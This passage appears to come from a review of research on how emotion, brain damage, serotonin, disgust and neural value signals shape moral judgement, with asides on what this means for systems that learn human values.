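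Shard theory resembles Crockett's voting systems, but it has many voters instead of three, and each votes only when something activates it. It also makes a prediction that the other accounts do not. Suppose Ruth's parents rewarded her for owning up face to face, while her sister learned honesty from an employer who praised her for accurate accounts. The sisters now agree about the consequences of lying, and the idea of deceit feels equally bad to both. Shard theory predicts that Ruth will be more honest with Daniel than on an expenses form, and that her sister will do the reverse. On de Font-Reaulx's account, the sisters should make the same choices, because their beliefs and basic values are the same. On Sotala's, each should avoid whatever she recognises as deceit, wherever she is. Theories of constructed preference predict that the wording of a question matters, but not that its effect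 depends on what each sister's parents or employer rewarded. Crockett's theory could predict the difference only if people store a separate model-free value for each kind of situation.

No experiment described here tested this prediction, and one result fits it poorly. If rewards in a setting build up the influences that are active there, presenting gambles as online jobs should have affected experienced online workers most. Forsgren and colleagues found that it affected them much less than it did people who had done few such jobs. A defender could answer that the inexperienced people brought shards from ordinary employment, but if a defender can name a new shard after each surprising result, no result counts against the theory. A fair test would have to use people's reward histories to predict beforehand where each of them will be honest.

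ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, raises a different objection. The theory's emphasis on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning, but the theory does not address top-down influences that might make values less tied to particular settings. For example, Ruth might read an argument about white lies and become more honest in conversations, letters and expenses forms all at once, although nobody had rewarded her for honesty in any of them.

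If Ruth's honesty does depend on the setting, a system that learned one average figure for it would be wrong about her in almost every situation. It should instead learn which situations prompt her to be honest. It would also have to account for the interview about her values being a situation itself, since Ruth may answer questions calmly there but choose differently when Daniel is sitting opposite her.

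## What happens to moral choice when emotion is removed, dampened or added

If Ruth's calm interview answers don't match what she does in front of Daniel, it may be because she feels more when he is there. But she also notices more and has more to lose. To isolate the effect of emotion, researchers need cases where emotion changes and everything else stays the same. Brain damage has done roughly this to a small number of patients. Researchers have also tried to do it in healthy volunteers, with drugs, bad smells and bitter drinks.

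### Gut feelings and four decks of cards

Phineas Gage survived an iron bar passing through his head in the nineteenth century, and afterwards would not have sold a few pebbles for $1,000. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, retell his story alongside that of a later patient, EVR, who lost parts of both frontal lobes. EVR could spend hours choosing a restaurant. He compared menus and seating plans, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still couldn't decide. Against his family's advice, he put all his savings into a business with a man who had been fired from his job, and went bankrupt. Both men seemed as intelligent as before, and both had damage that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region behind the forehead.

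The neurologist Antonio Damasio explained such cases with the somatic marker hypothesis. When a person considers an option, the body, or the brain's representation of the body, reacts as it did to the outcomes of similar past options. This reaction marks the option as good or bad. EVR might have kept his money if his stomach had sunk at the thought of that business partner. Damasio thought that these markers could be felt as conscious gut feelings or could guide people without their awareness. His hypothesis is close to Sotala's theory that values are concepts with feelings attached, except that Damasio ties the feeling to the body.

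Damasio and his colleagues tested the idea with a card game, the Iowa gambling task. Players choose 100 cards from four decks. Every card in two of the decks wins $100 in play money, and every card in the other two wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. In one of the $100 decks, the first nine cards carry no loss and the tenth carries a loss of $1,250, so the first ten cards win $1,000 and lose $1,250, an average loss of $25 a card. The other $100 deck has the same average loss, but its penalties are smaller and more frequent. The $50 decks gain an average of $25 a card.

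In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, during a card game. Healthy players came to sweat more before taking a card from a bad deck than from a good one, apparently before they could say which decks were bad. Patients with vmPFC damage didn't develop this response. They kept choosing from the bad decks, even though some could correctly say which decks were bad.

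### What the players knew

The 1997 experimenters had asked players only broad questions about what was going on in the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than these questions revealed. They had 20 students play the game and, after the first 20 cards and every ten cards after that, asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average payoff, and name the one deck they would keep. They counted a deck as good if it had been good for that player so far, because the $100 decks are better at the beginning.

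Each time players were asked, most could already identify one of the two best decks as the best. They reported this more reliably than they acted on it. Apart from a few early choices that were probably luck, only two players chose well without a numerical estimate to support the choice. One had been choosing more or less at random, and the other could explain her choices in words.

Another possible explanation is that the sweating reflects how much is at stake. Maia and McClelland describe a version of the game by Tomb and colleagues in which the *good* decks had the larger swings between winning and losing. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, which they clearly preferred. Damasio's group replied that the sweating might express a bad feeling in the first version and a good one in the second. That is possible, but then no one could tell from the sweating alone which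 deck to avoid.

Patients may have done badly because the $100 decks pay so well at first. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, and patients with vmPFC damage then played about as well as healthy people. The patients seem to have trouble giving up a choice that used to pay. In simpler tasks, patients with damage in this part of the brain could report that the rewards had switched but kept choosing as before.

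Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, point out that Maia and McClelland tested no patients and didn't measure skin conductance. Maia and McClelland also accept that players might not use the knowledge they report. Even so, the claim that the body guides people before they know anything has lost its main support. The remaining evidence is the gap between what these patients know and what they do. Emotion might normally connect knowledge to choice, but the damage might instead have cut some other connection between them. A value-learning system that asked such a patient which deck was better would get the right answer, but would then wrongly predict which deck the patient would choose next.

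### Patients who would sacrifice one person

The card game involves choices about money, but Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied moral ones. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, they gave moral dilemmas to six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain. The patients' general intelligence was broadly intact, but all six had weak bodily reactions to disturbing pictures, and five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. They were compared with 12 healthy people and 12 patients whose brain damage had spared the areas thought to matter for emotion.

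Participants answered yes or no to 50 questions about what they would do. Eighteen had no moral content, 11 involved indirect harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person, and 21 involved direct harm, such as pushing someone in front of it. The groups did not differ reliably on the non-moral or indirect-harm questions. On the direct-harm questions, the odds that a patient with vmPFC damage would say yes were 2.8 times those of a healthy person and 3.3 times those of a patient with other brain damage.

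The difference came entirely from 13 of those 21 questions, in which the harm would prevent a greater one. One was whether you would smother your baby to save a group of people. On these 13 questions, the vmPFC patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If 40 per cent of healthy people would smother the baby, that ratio would mean about 76 per cent of the patients would. Every vmPFC patient said no to the other eight questions, which described harm with little to justify it, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

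With six patients, one person's answer moves the group's percentage by 17 points, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than 4.7. But the patients were more willing than either comparison group in all 13 dilemmas, and other researchers have found the same tendency. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists similar results for frontal head injuries and for a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. Messimeris and colleagues consider the effect on moral judgement well established, although they note that later work also found it for indirect harm.

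### Whether the missing emotion explains it

Skin conductance links the patients' answers to emotion. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people whose skin conductance reacts more strongly to such dilemmas are less likely to endorse the harm, and that patients with vmPFC damage endorse it without showing the reaction first. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, were more aroused during the dilemmas than healthy people and approved of sacrificing one person less often. So brain damage doesn't always make people more willing to sacrifice someone.

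The evidence from healthy people is less consistent. In *Valence of emotions and moral decision-making*, Carmona-Perera, Martí-García and colleagues (2013) showed 95 adults pleasant and unpleasant pictures, and report that those who found the unpleasant ones less unpleasant made more utilitarian choices. But the correlation they give is negative, which on the scale they describe would mean that these people made fewer utilitarian choices. People who felt more emotionally aroused by pictures of violence and poverty also made more utilitarian choices, which we would not expect if weak emotion caused such choices.

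The damage affects more than emotion. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes experiments in which these patients judged people mainly by the outcomes of their actions and paid little attention to their intentions. They would blame someone who tries and fails to poison a friend less than most people would. This could make pushing the man off the footbridge more acceptable to them even if their emotions were unchanged, because part of the usual objection is that you intend to use his body to stop the trolley.

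If lost emotion does explain the result, the result supports the idea that feelings help people refuse direct harm, but the simplest theory of values as feelings would not have predicted it. If all values are feelings attached to concepts, damage that blunts feeling should weaken the value of the five lives as well as the objection to killing the one. The patients should then have become indifferent or erratic. Instead, they became more willing to kill for a good outcome but still refused to abandon the baby, although healthy people rated the two kinds of direct harm as equally emotional. Sotala's theory gives no reason to expect this pattern.

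Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they could still state, such as not harming people and saving as many as possible. Both rules forbid abandoning the baby, so that case is easy. In the harder dilemmas the rules conflict, and the patients lack the emotion that usually settles the conflict. But this explanation does not show why the patients chose to save more people. If they knew both rules equally well, they could just as easily have followed the one against harm.

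A defender of the feeling theory could say that the patients lost some feelings and kept others. Their baseline mood was normal, and Messimeris and colleagues report that patients with vmPFC damage enjoy winning money as much as other people do. Perhaps they no longer recoil from killing but still feel good about a rescue. The theory would then have to specify which feelings encode which values, and a system that measured only how emotional someone was could not tell those feelings apart.

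### What else the damage changes

Koenigs and colleagues call the patients' choices utilitarian because those choices favour greater total welfare. Kahane and Shackel (2008) object that researchers can't establish a utilitarian tendency unless they classify dilemmas by their content. Koenigs and colleagues had instead sorted theirs by how emotional people found them and how much people agreed on the answers.

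How the patients share money adds to this doubt. In studies that Messimeris and colleagues review, patients with vmPFC damage gave less than others did to anonymous strangers, even strangers who were suffering. When someone entrusted them with money, which the experimenter then tripled, they also returned less of it than others did. The patients seem to object less to causing harm, rather than to care unusually strongly about everyone's welfare. A system that inferred from their dilemma answers that they wanted to maximise welfare would badly mispredict how they share money.

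The review also counts against the idea that the vmPFC stores a person's values. If it did, people who lost the region should choose almost at random. Their preferences vary more from one occasion to the next, but they can still make choices, and they seldom prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A. Their most consistent problem is updating values when circumstances change. After eating their fill of one food, for example, patients kept choosing the pictures or objects they had learned to associate with it. So the region may help to adjust values to the present situation, while other parts of the brain also encode them. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, likewise describe its exact function in moral judgement as unsettled.

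Differences between patients may explain much of the disagreement between studies. Most patients had damage on only one side of the brain, so the other side may have compensated. Tumours grow slowly and give the brain time to adapt, whereas a burst blood vessel does not. Of Koenigs and colleagues' six patients, two had had tumours removed and four had had burst aneurysms. Groups this small cannot show whether the cause of the damage matters, or which part of the damaged area affects moral choice.

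### Raising serotonin

A drug can change the same person's brain for a few hours, and researchers can assign it at random. In 2010 Molly Crockett and others gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of the chemical messenger serotonin. They compared it with a placebo and a different drug (MindBlog, 2010). Volunteers on citalopram were more likely to say that harming one person to save several was forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid.

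Citalopram also made the volunteers refuse unfair offers less often in the ultimatum game. Crockett proposes that serotonin makes people more averse to harming others, which would explain both results because refusing an offer harms the other player by leaving both with nothing. The drug had stronger effects on people high in empathy, which fits this explanation.

Another possibility is that the drug just makes people hold back. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* reports that people normally slow down or stop when they expect something bad, and that a modest reduction in serotonin abolishes this response. The dilemmas cannot separate caution from concern for the victim, since both favour doing nothing. The ultimatum game separates them better, since players have to respond either way. Later, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine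 on the Valuation of Harm*, studied people's reluctance to inflict pain on others rather than their responses to imaginary deaths. According to *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, the study found that raising serotonin increased aversion to harm and raising dopamine reduced altruism.

The citalopram experiment used dilemmas with innocent victims and no agreed answer, so it doesn't show that the drug makes people passive in the face of every harm. *Normal Human Variation* discusses Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on a flight while others stayed in their seats. Two philosophers had asked whether he would have done so if he had been averse to harming people. His case differs from the experiment's dilemmas because the person he harmed was a terrorist and almost everyone agrees that he was right.

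### One explanation for the damage and the drug

The patients approved of more harm in the dilemmas and, in the first studies, refused more unfair offers, whereas the volunteers on citalopram approved of less harm and refused fewer offers. *The role of social cognition in decision making* treats the patients' two results as contradictory if the patients had simply lost emotion, because people without emotion should accept any offer of money. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the patients are emotionally flat most of the time but lose their temper when provoked. A weaker aversion to harming others would explain both results without assuming that the patients lose their temper. However, in one later study the patients refused no more offers than usual when they could see the cash, and in another they accepted more unfair offers than other people did, so the ultimatum game results are weak support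 for any explanation.

Crockett explains the dilemmas with the voting model. In this account, the brain region damaged in the patients brings model-free values into moral judgements, so damage removes a vote against pushing; serotonin strengthens the Pavlovian tendency to hold back. The table applies these two changes to the earlier invented scores for the footbridge and the trapdoor. It also includes the case of abandoning a baby, with scores of −4, −3 and −2. Percentages show the probability of acting.

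| Action | Normal | Without the model-free vote | With the Pavlovian vote half as strong again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | 27% | 88% | 12% |
| Open the trapdoor | 88% | 95% | 82% |
| Abandon the baby | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Both changes have their largest effect on pushing. Neither makes anyone abandon a baby, because doing so also has bad consequences. Either change fits the evidence better than a general loss of feeling does.

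The voting model can describe the patients' moral choices, but it does not yet explain why vmPFC damage would remove the model-free vote in particular. Crockett says that the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the vmPFC, helps to combine model-free *and* model-based values, so damage might be expected to weaken both. The patients' trouble with food supports this expectation, because someone who worked out the consequences would stop choosing a food they were sick of. The lesion studies also suggest that vmPFC damage impairs learning the value of objects more than learning the value of actions, although Crockett's model-free values belong to actions.

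### Making people disgusted

If emotion causes moral judgements, adding emotion should make them harsher. Disgust is useful for testing this because people can feel it when nobody has done anything wrong. Anger usually comes with the thought that somebody has done wrong, so making people angry might also change their moral beliefs.

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) describes the early experiments. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, such as "often". The participants judged wrongdoing more harshly when the description contained their word. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues found that people who had smelled a novelty fart spray also made harsher judgements. A filthy desk and a film scene set in a revolting toilet had the same effect, but only on people who paid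 close attention to their own bodies.

Other experimenters found no effect. One team repeated a study in which washing one's hands had softened people's judgements. They had a 99 per cent chance of detecting the original effect, but didn't find it. Landy and Goodwin therefore collected 50 published and unpublished experiments on whether disgust makes judgements harsher, and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of wrongness where ratings have a standard deviation of 14 points, disgust would raise a rating by about 1.5 points.

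Even that estimate may be too high. The average was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, although this difference could be due to chance. Results from small experiments vary widely by chance, so if researchers published all of them, unusually low results should roughly balance unusually high ones. The published experiments had too few low results. A standard correction estimated that ten were missing, and filling them in brought the average to −0.01, with a plausible range from −0.12 to 0.10. This doesn't prove that the effect is zero, because the correction assumes that missing studies caused the imbalance, but it makes a large effect unlikely.

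Disgusting tastes and smells had seemed to affect moral judgment more than other sources of disgust. In the most striking study, published in 2011, Kendall Eskine and colleagues had 57 people drink Swedish Bitters, fruit punch or water before judging six acts, including shoplifting and eating one's own dead dog. Those who drank the bitters judged the acts more harshly, by more than a standard deviation. In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people. Participants rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, compared with 1.4 for water. Their average ratings of wrongness, out of 100, were 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink.

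In one analysis, the small difference between the bitter drink and water was statistically reliable. But the people who drank fruit punch judged most harshly, so disgust is an unlikely explanation. The six ratings were also not very consistent with one another, which makes a very small effect harder to detect, though an effect as large as the original one would still have been obvious.

Disgust could still influence morality over a longer period. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined results from 72,443 people and found that those who are more easily disgusted in general also judge more harshly. The correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's judgements, and it is unclear whether disgust causes the harsher judgement or the reverse. Landy and Goodwin suggest that people with strict standards may notice more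 of what disgusts them, such as dog mess that an owner should have picked up. *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* still treats the role of disgust as debated. The boldest claim, that a passing feeling of disgust can make a harmless act seem wrong, has done badly in experiments, including those in *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions*.

### Feelings about the act and feelings about something else

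Suppose the café where Ruth meets Daniel smells of drains. The disgust experiments suggest that the smell will hardly affect how wrong she thinks it is to lie to him. If she judged simply by how she felt at that moment, the smell should make a difference. Landy and Goodwin think such experiments were perhaps the best evidence that emotion drives moral judgement, so finding such a small effect weakens the support for Haidt's theory. But Haidt can still say that her feeling about the lie itself produces her judgement, because the experiments didn't change how people felt about the act they were judging.

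Sotala and Carruthers can give the same reply. A bad smell is not attached to the concept of deceit, and it represents the drains as bad, not the lie. In Byrnes's averaging model, the smell can make any thought less appealing, but only to the extent that Ruth is paying attention to the smell. All of these theories are consistent with the disgust results. They have more difficulty explaining why the patients' values did not weaken evenly, which Crockett's model of separate votes explains better.

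Comparing brain damage with disgust is not a fair test of whether a feeling must be about the act to affect moral judgement, because permanent brain damage is also a stronger intervention than a fart spray, which wears off. The citalopram experiment reduces this problem a little, since a temporary change in how people respond to harm did shift their judgements. A better test would produce equally strong feelings about the act and about something irrelevant, then compare their effects on the same judgement.

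None of these experiments shows what people would do on a real footbridge. This limitation is especially serious for the patients, because what they do differs from what they say even in a card game, so one who says he would push the man might not do it.

Given the disgust results, a value-learning system can largely ignore whether someone has just tasted something horrible when they answer a moral question. Citalopram is harder to account for, because people take it for months and it seems to change how they respond to harm itself. If Ruth started taking it and became less willing to hurt Daniel by telling him the truth, the system could not determine from her answers alone whether she now cared more about his feelings or just found it harder to speak.

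## What brain recordings show about moral and other values

If Ruth decided what to tell Daniel while lying in a brain scanner, researchers could look for brain activity that varies with how much each option is worth to her. This might show them what citalopram had changed, but only if they knew which activity encodes a value. Most of the evidence comes from choices about juice, snacks and money, and the few studies of moral choices have produced conflicting results on whether the same brain regions are involved.

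### How researchers look for a value

No instrument measures a value directly, so researchers first infer it from choices. Suppose someone offers you 20 Swiss francs today or 60 francs in a few months. People usually value delayed money less, and a standard formula for how much less is

SV = A / (1 + K × T)

SV is the subjective value of the delayed offer, A is the amount of money, and T is how long the wait seems to you on a scale from 0 to 100. K measures your impatience, and researchers choose the K that best fits your choices over many offers. If T is 50 and K is 0.01, the 60 francs are worth 60/1.5 = 40 francs to you, so you would wait. If K is 0.043, they are worth about 19 francs, so you would take the 20 francs.

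The researchers then calculate SV for every offer you saw in the scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nearby neurons, and the researchers look for regions where this signal rises and falls with SV. A larger sum has a higher SV for everyone, so the signal in a region that tracked only the amount of money would also correlate somewhat with SV.

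### One scale for different goods

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), a region just behind the eyes and next to the vmPFC. Some papers use the two names for the same area. Their monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is as likely to choose three drops of juice B as one drop of juice A, a drop of A is worth three drops of B to that monkey. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) describes three groups of neurons identified in such experiments. Offer value cells follow the value of one of the offers, chosen juice cells follow which juice the monkey picks, and chosen value cells follow the value of whatever it picks.

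The chosen value cells are the best evidence here for a common currency, the hypothesis that the brain puts all goods on one scale so that it can compare them. A chosen value cell responds similarly to one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B, which differ in taste and number and have only their value to the monkey in common. An offer value cell for juice A, by contrast, might only track the number of drops of A. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* describes recordings from 786 neurons in two monkeys. The neurons' responses typically did not depend on where the offers appeared, so the neurons were not just preparing an eye movement.

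However, the neurons' scale changes with the range of values on offer. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, the firing rate of an offer value cell rises linearly with value, but less steeply when the offers cover a wider range. Suppose a cell fires between 0 and 20 times a second. If the offers range from 0 to 4 units of value, an offer of 2 units makes it fire 10 times a second. If they range from 0 to 10, the same offer makes it fire only 4 times a second. The monkeys' preferences stay the same when the range changes, so the decision circuit must correct for this somewhere. A researcher could not tell what an offer was worth from the cell's firing rate without knowing the range.

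Imaging studies suggest that in people, too, a single brain area responds to the value of different goods. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment by Chib and colleagues in which activity in one part of the vmPFC tracked how much people would pay for goods as different as snacks and trinkets. Clithero and Rangel pooled many such studies and concluded that the brain has a core valuation system. Walasek and Brown, who doubt that people have a common scale, list similar findings for smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. They also describe an experiment in which activity in part of this region tracked the rate at which people would exchange money for a look at an attractive face.

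But *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that activity in the same place does not prove that there is a common scale. A scanner measures many thousands of neurons together, so one set could respond to snacks and a neighbouring set to money. *Common Sense in Choice* (Shuster and Levy, 2018) used a stricter test, in which people chose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw on a screen or heard read aloud. A program trained to recognise the value of lotteries from brain activity while people were looking at them could also do so while people were listening. But visual and auditory areas responded to value too, so a value signal alone does not show that a region specialises in value.

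A region may also respond to how important an outcome is, whether good or bad. The table shows why experiments that use only rewards cannot detect this.

| Outcome | Value | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Win $10 | +10 | 10 |
| Win $1 | +1 | 1 |
| Lose $1 | −1 | 1 |
| Lose $10 | −10 | 10 |

Value and importance are the same in the first two rows but uncorrelated across all four, so an experiment that includes losses can separate them.

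Another possibility is that the signal reflects attention. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017) combined 466 imaging experiments in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity* and found that value signals in the vmPFC and the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain, overlap considerably with the default mode network, which is most active when people are not occupied with a task. An excellent offer is easy to accept, so some of the extra activity might come from drifting attention.

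### Stimulating and silencing the neurons

Experimenters can change these signals to test whether they affect choice. In a 2020 experiment that Ballesta and colleagues summarise, researchers passed a current of about 50 microamps into monkeys' OFC during an offer. This pushed the monkeys towards whichever juice had the wider range of values, as we should expect if the neurons encode value. Suppose the current makes every offer value cell fire 2 more times a second. With the invented numbers above, that is equivalent to adding 0.4 units of value for a juice that ranges from 0 to 4, and 1 unit for a juice that ranges from 0 to 10.

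In their 2022 paper, Ballesta and colleagues used much weaker currents, of 5 to 15 microamps, in 91 sessions with two monkeys. They offered the juices one after the other. Stimulation during the second offer, but not the first, made the monkeys' choices less consistent without favouring either juice. A monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both, so Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the OFC contributes to the comparison. The monkeys did not respond more slowly or make more errors, so they had probably not just lost interest.

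Silencing the region gave a different result in rats. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained six rats to choose between food pellets with flavours such as banana and bacon, and used light to silence the medial OFC while the rats chose. On average, the rats treated about 1.65 pellets of the less preferred flavour as equal to one of the other, whether the light was on or off. The experiment would have detected a change of about a tenth. The silencing also disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a task where each reward takes more effort than the last, which shows that it worked. The same team had already found that silencing the lateral OFC did not affect choice either.

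Ballesta and colleagues report that silencing the OFC had yet another effect in mice, which fell back on simple habits, such as repeating their last choice or always licking on one side. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* likewise describes the results of damaging or silencing the region as conflicting.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences between species, but stimulation and silencing also test different things. Stimulation puts a false signal into a circuit the animal is using, which can distort its choice even if it could have chosen well without that circuit. Silencing the circuit may let others take over. Gardner and colleagues think that several overlapping circuits support this kind of choice. Their rats also had a lot of practice, and Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) point out in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex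 to signal values* that animals do not need the OFC for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly.

Several circuits in the brain may calculate conflicting values. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, suggest that such conflicts might explain some irrational choices, such as those that change with the wording of the options. They describe recordings from monkeys and rats in which value signals appeared earlier in the ventral striatum, a deeper region that receives dopamine, than in the vmPFC or OFC. This fits Crockett's idea that separate systems each contribute to the choice of an action better than the idea of a single store of values, although the recordings do not show that the regions correspond to Crockett's three systems.

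### Greene's scans and the inference to emotion

In 2001 Greene and colleagues published the brain scans that Greene used to support the dual-process theory. In each of two experiments, nine people read 60 dilemmas. Some were "personal" moral dilemmas like the footbridge case, some were "impersonal" ones like the switch case, and the rest were not moral. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, and less in some areas that help people hold information in mind. Earlier studies had linked the more active areas to emotion, so Greene and colleagues concluded that personal dilemmas engage people's emotions more.

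This conclusion runs from an active region to a mental process, and the strength of such an inference depends on what else activates the region. Suppose a region becomes active in 60 per cent of tasks that involve strong emotion and 40 per cent of tasks that do not. If you begin by thinking that emotion is as likely as not, then finding the region active raises the probability to

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

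Inferring emotion from activity in the posterior cingulate and parts of the medial frontal lobe is hardly better than guessing. These regions belong to the default mode network, and they also become active when people imagine scenes or think about other people. A dilemma about pushing a man to his death could make people do both, whatever they feel. Greene's scans show that the brain responds differently to the two kinds of dilemma, but the patients with vmPFC damage are better evidence that emotion is involved.

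Researchers have also drawn similar conclusions about general values. In *Moral Concepts Set Decision Strategies to Abstract Values*, Caspers, Heim and colleagues (2011) scanned 38 people while they chose the more appealing of two words, such as "power" and "community". The 14 who mostly chose individualistic words had more activity in the left amygdala than the 24 who mostly chose collectivistic ones. Caspers and colleagues concluded that the individualists used a "fight-and-flight" strategy. But the amygdala responds to good and important things as well as to threats, so its activity alone doesn't show that they used this strategy. The researchers also didn't correct their statistical threshold for searching the whole brain, which makes a chance finding more likely.

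### Saving lives and waiting for money

*Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* (Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues, 2021) tested whether moral values share a scale with money. In the study, 25 students in Zurich did two tasks with the same mathematical structure. In one, they chose between 20 francs now and up to 120 francs after a delay of up to six months. In the other, they could switch off a coma patient's life support and use his organs to save between one and ten people, or leave him alive and let the others die. The patient had one of six criminal histories, from no record to serial killer.

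The moral formula resembles the financial one:

SV = L / (1 + K × D)

L is the number of people the organs would save, and D is the participant's own rating, from 0 to 100, of how much the patient deserves protection. (Ugazio and colleagues describe D as the wrongness of the patient's crime, but the formula makes sense only if D is higher for a patient with a cleaner record, which is how they interpret their results.) Suppose K is 0.1 and the organs would save ten people. If the patient is a serial killer with a D of 5, the value of sacrificing him is 10/1.5, or about 6.7. If he has no criminal record and a D of 90, the value is 10/10, or 1.

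Both formulas fitted the students' choices well, and decisions took about 1.2 seconds in both tasks. A student's K for money did not predict their K for lives. In the scans, activity in the right temporo-parietal junction (TPJ), an area above and behind the ear, rose with the value of sparing the patient, as did activity in the posterior cingulate and part of the right prefrontal cortex. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex correlated instead with the value of delayed money. Ugazio and colleagues conclude that the brain represents the values of lives and money on at least partly different scales.

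The TPJ helps people think about others' minds and intentions, so its activity may reflect how much the students thought about the patient and what he had done. Because D affects SV, a region whose activity followed only D would also correlate with SV. In that case, the TPJ would still matter for moral choice, but it would supply information for the valuation rather than encode the result.

The evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex responds only to the value of money is also weaker than it looks. Ugazio and colleagues compared its response to the value of delayed money with its response to the value of *sparing* the patient, which is the reverse of the value of saving the group. Suppose the region uses a common scale, and its activity rises by 1 for each unit of value, whether the gain is delayed money or a larger group of people saved. Its response to the value of sparing the patient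 would then be −1, and the difference between the two responses would be 1 − (−1) = 2. A region that uses a common scale would therefore pass this test for responding specifically to money.

A better test looked for regions that responded positively to both delayed money and saving the group. It found none, but with 25 people it could easily have missed a weak signal. Ugazio and colleagues acknowledge that a finer analysis of activity patterns might still find moral value in the vmPFC. The main peaks for money were also near the top of the frontal lobe, not in the vmPFC, which is near the bottom. A separate analysis did find a stronger response to money in regions that earlier studies had linked to financial value, but it used the same comparison.

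### Money from someone else's pain

In a 2017 study by Crockett and colleagues, 28 people chose between a smaller sum of money with fewer electric shocks and a larger sum with more shocks. The participant always got the money, but on some trials a stranger got the shocks. MIT's *Moral decision making computational insights and neural mechanisms* reports that, across several experiments, most people would rather hurt themselves than a stranger for profit.

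In the model from this line of research, the value of choosing the more harmful option is

V = (1 − κ)m − κs

Here m is the extra money, s is the number of extra shocks, and κ is the weight the person gives to harm. Suppose the harmful option brings 5 more units of money and 6 more shocks. If a participant's κ is 0.3 for their own pain, V = 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.7 and they accept. If their κ is 0.5 for a stranger's pain, V = 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 6 = −0.5 and they refuse.

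The higher κ reduces the weight of the money and increases the weight of the shocks, so it does not show why people refuse. They might mind a stranger's pain more than their own, or money might appeal to them less when they get it by hurting someone. The scans supported the second explanation. People with stronger moral preferences had a weaker response in the striatum to money from harming others. The left TPJ responded to the stranger's pain, but people with larger responses there did not make more moral choices. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgo Self-Interest for Others' Sake*, Crockett describes a region of the prefrontal cortex that responded most when people could inflict a lot of pain for very little money, and that communicated more with the striatum when they refused.

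The result for pain is uncertain because the experiment included only 28 people. The estimated correlation between brain response and moral preference was −0.14, with a plausible range from −0.46 to 0.26, so a modest link in either direction remains possible. Still, the experiment used brain recordings to compare two explanations that the choices alone could not separate.

Crockett's results place moral considerations in the brain's system for valuing money, which seems to conflict with the results of Ugazio and colleagues. Ugazio and colleagues reply that every choice in such experiments involves money, so the signal may show only how morality changes the value of money. *Neural basis of corruption in power-holders* supports a compromise. It reports that when people considered taking a bribe, the right TPJ represented the harm to a third party, the anterior insula represented the wrongness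 of conniving with the briber, and the vmPFC combined the two into one value signal. Perhaps the brain processes moral considerations in specialised areas and puts them on a common scale only when it has to trade them against money.

But vmPFC activity has also followed moral quantities when no money was involved. In 2010 Amitai Shenhav and Greene found that it tracked the expected number of deaths, which is the number of people who might die multiplied by the probability that they will. Ugazio and colleagues answer that this number is the same for everyone, so it is not a person's subjective value. The finding still counts against the idea that the vmPFC is involved only when money is at stake.

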